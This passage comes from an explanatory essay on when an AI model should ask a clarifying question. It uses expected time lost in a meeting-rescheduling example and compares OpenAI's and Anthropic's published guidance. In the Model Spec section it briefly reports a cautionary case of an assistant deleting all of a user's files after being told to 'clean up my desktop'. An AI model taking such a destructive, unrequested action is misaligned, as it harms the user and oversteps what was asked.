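| Moves the meeting to two o'clock | 40 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes |
| Moves the meeting to four o'clock | 60 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 minutes |
| Asks which the user meant | 0 | 1 minute |

Following the majority fails 40 users in 100. It also wastes twice as much time on average as following the minority, because its mistakes are worse. Asking is better than either, and would be worthwhile as long as it wasted less than the 12 minutes lost on average by following the minority. If Leila were on a long flight and waiting for her answer would waste more time than that, the assistant should move the meeting to four o'clock and tell her.

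Now suppose 99 users in 100 mean two o'clock. Moving the meeting to two would waste 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes to answer a question, so the assistant should move it without asking. With 98 users in 100, the average loss would be 1.2 minutes, and asking would be slightly better. In general, an assistant should ask when acting on its best guess would, on average, do more harm than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is based on this idea. The "value of information" in its title is how much better a decision becomes when one has the answer.

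It is hard to know what share of users hold each meaning. Leila can't say, because her meaning probably seems obvious to her. The assistant may not know either, since a model can give the same reading nearly every time even when people are divided. It could do better by learning about Leila. If she has always used "forward" to mean "earlier", it hardly matters what the other 99 users mean. A court that interprets a gym's standard form has to choose one meaning for every member, but an assistant can follow what each user meant.

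### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave, and OpenAI's guidance deals more directly with unclear requests. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world effects. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to both the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic relies more on general judgment. It wants models to apply broad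 principles "rather than mechanically following specific rules", because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, though it keeps some fixed rules for especially dangerous behaviour. This explanation concerns Anthropic's own rules, but a model that learned to look for the reasons behind them would presumably read a user's request in the same way. OpenAI's advice is closer to the reasoning in Leila's case, since it links asking to how much depends on a guess, though it leaves the model to judge how much that is.
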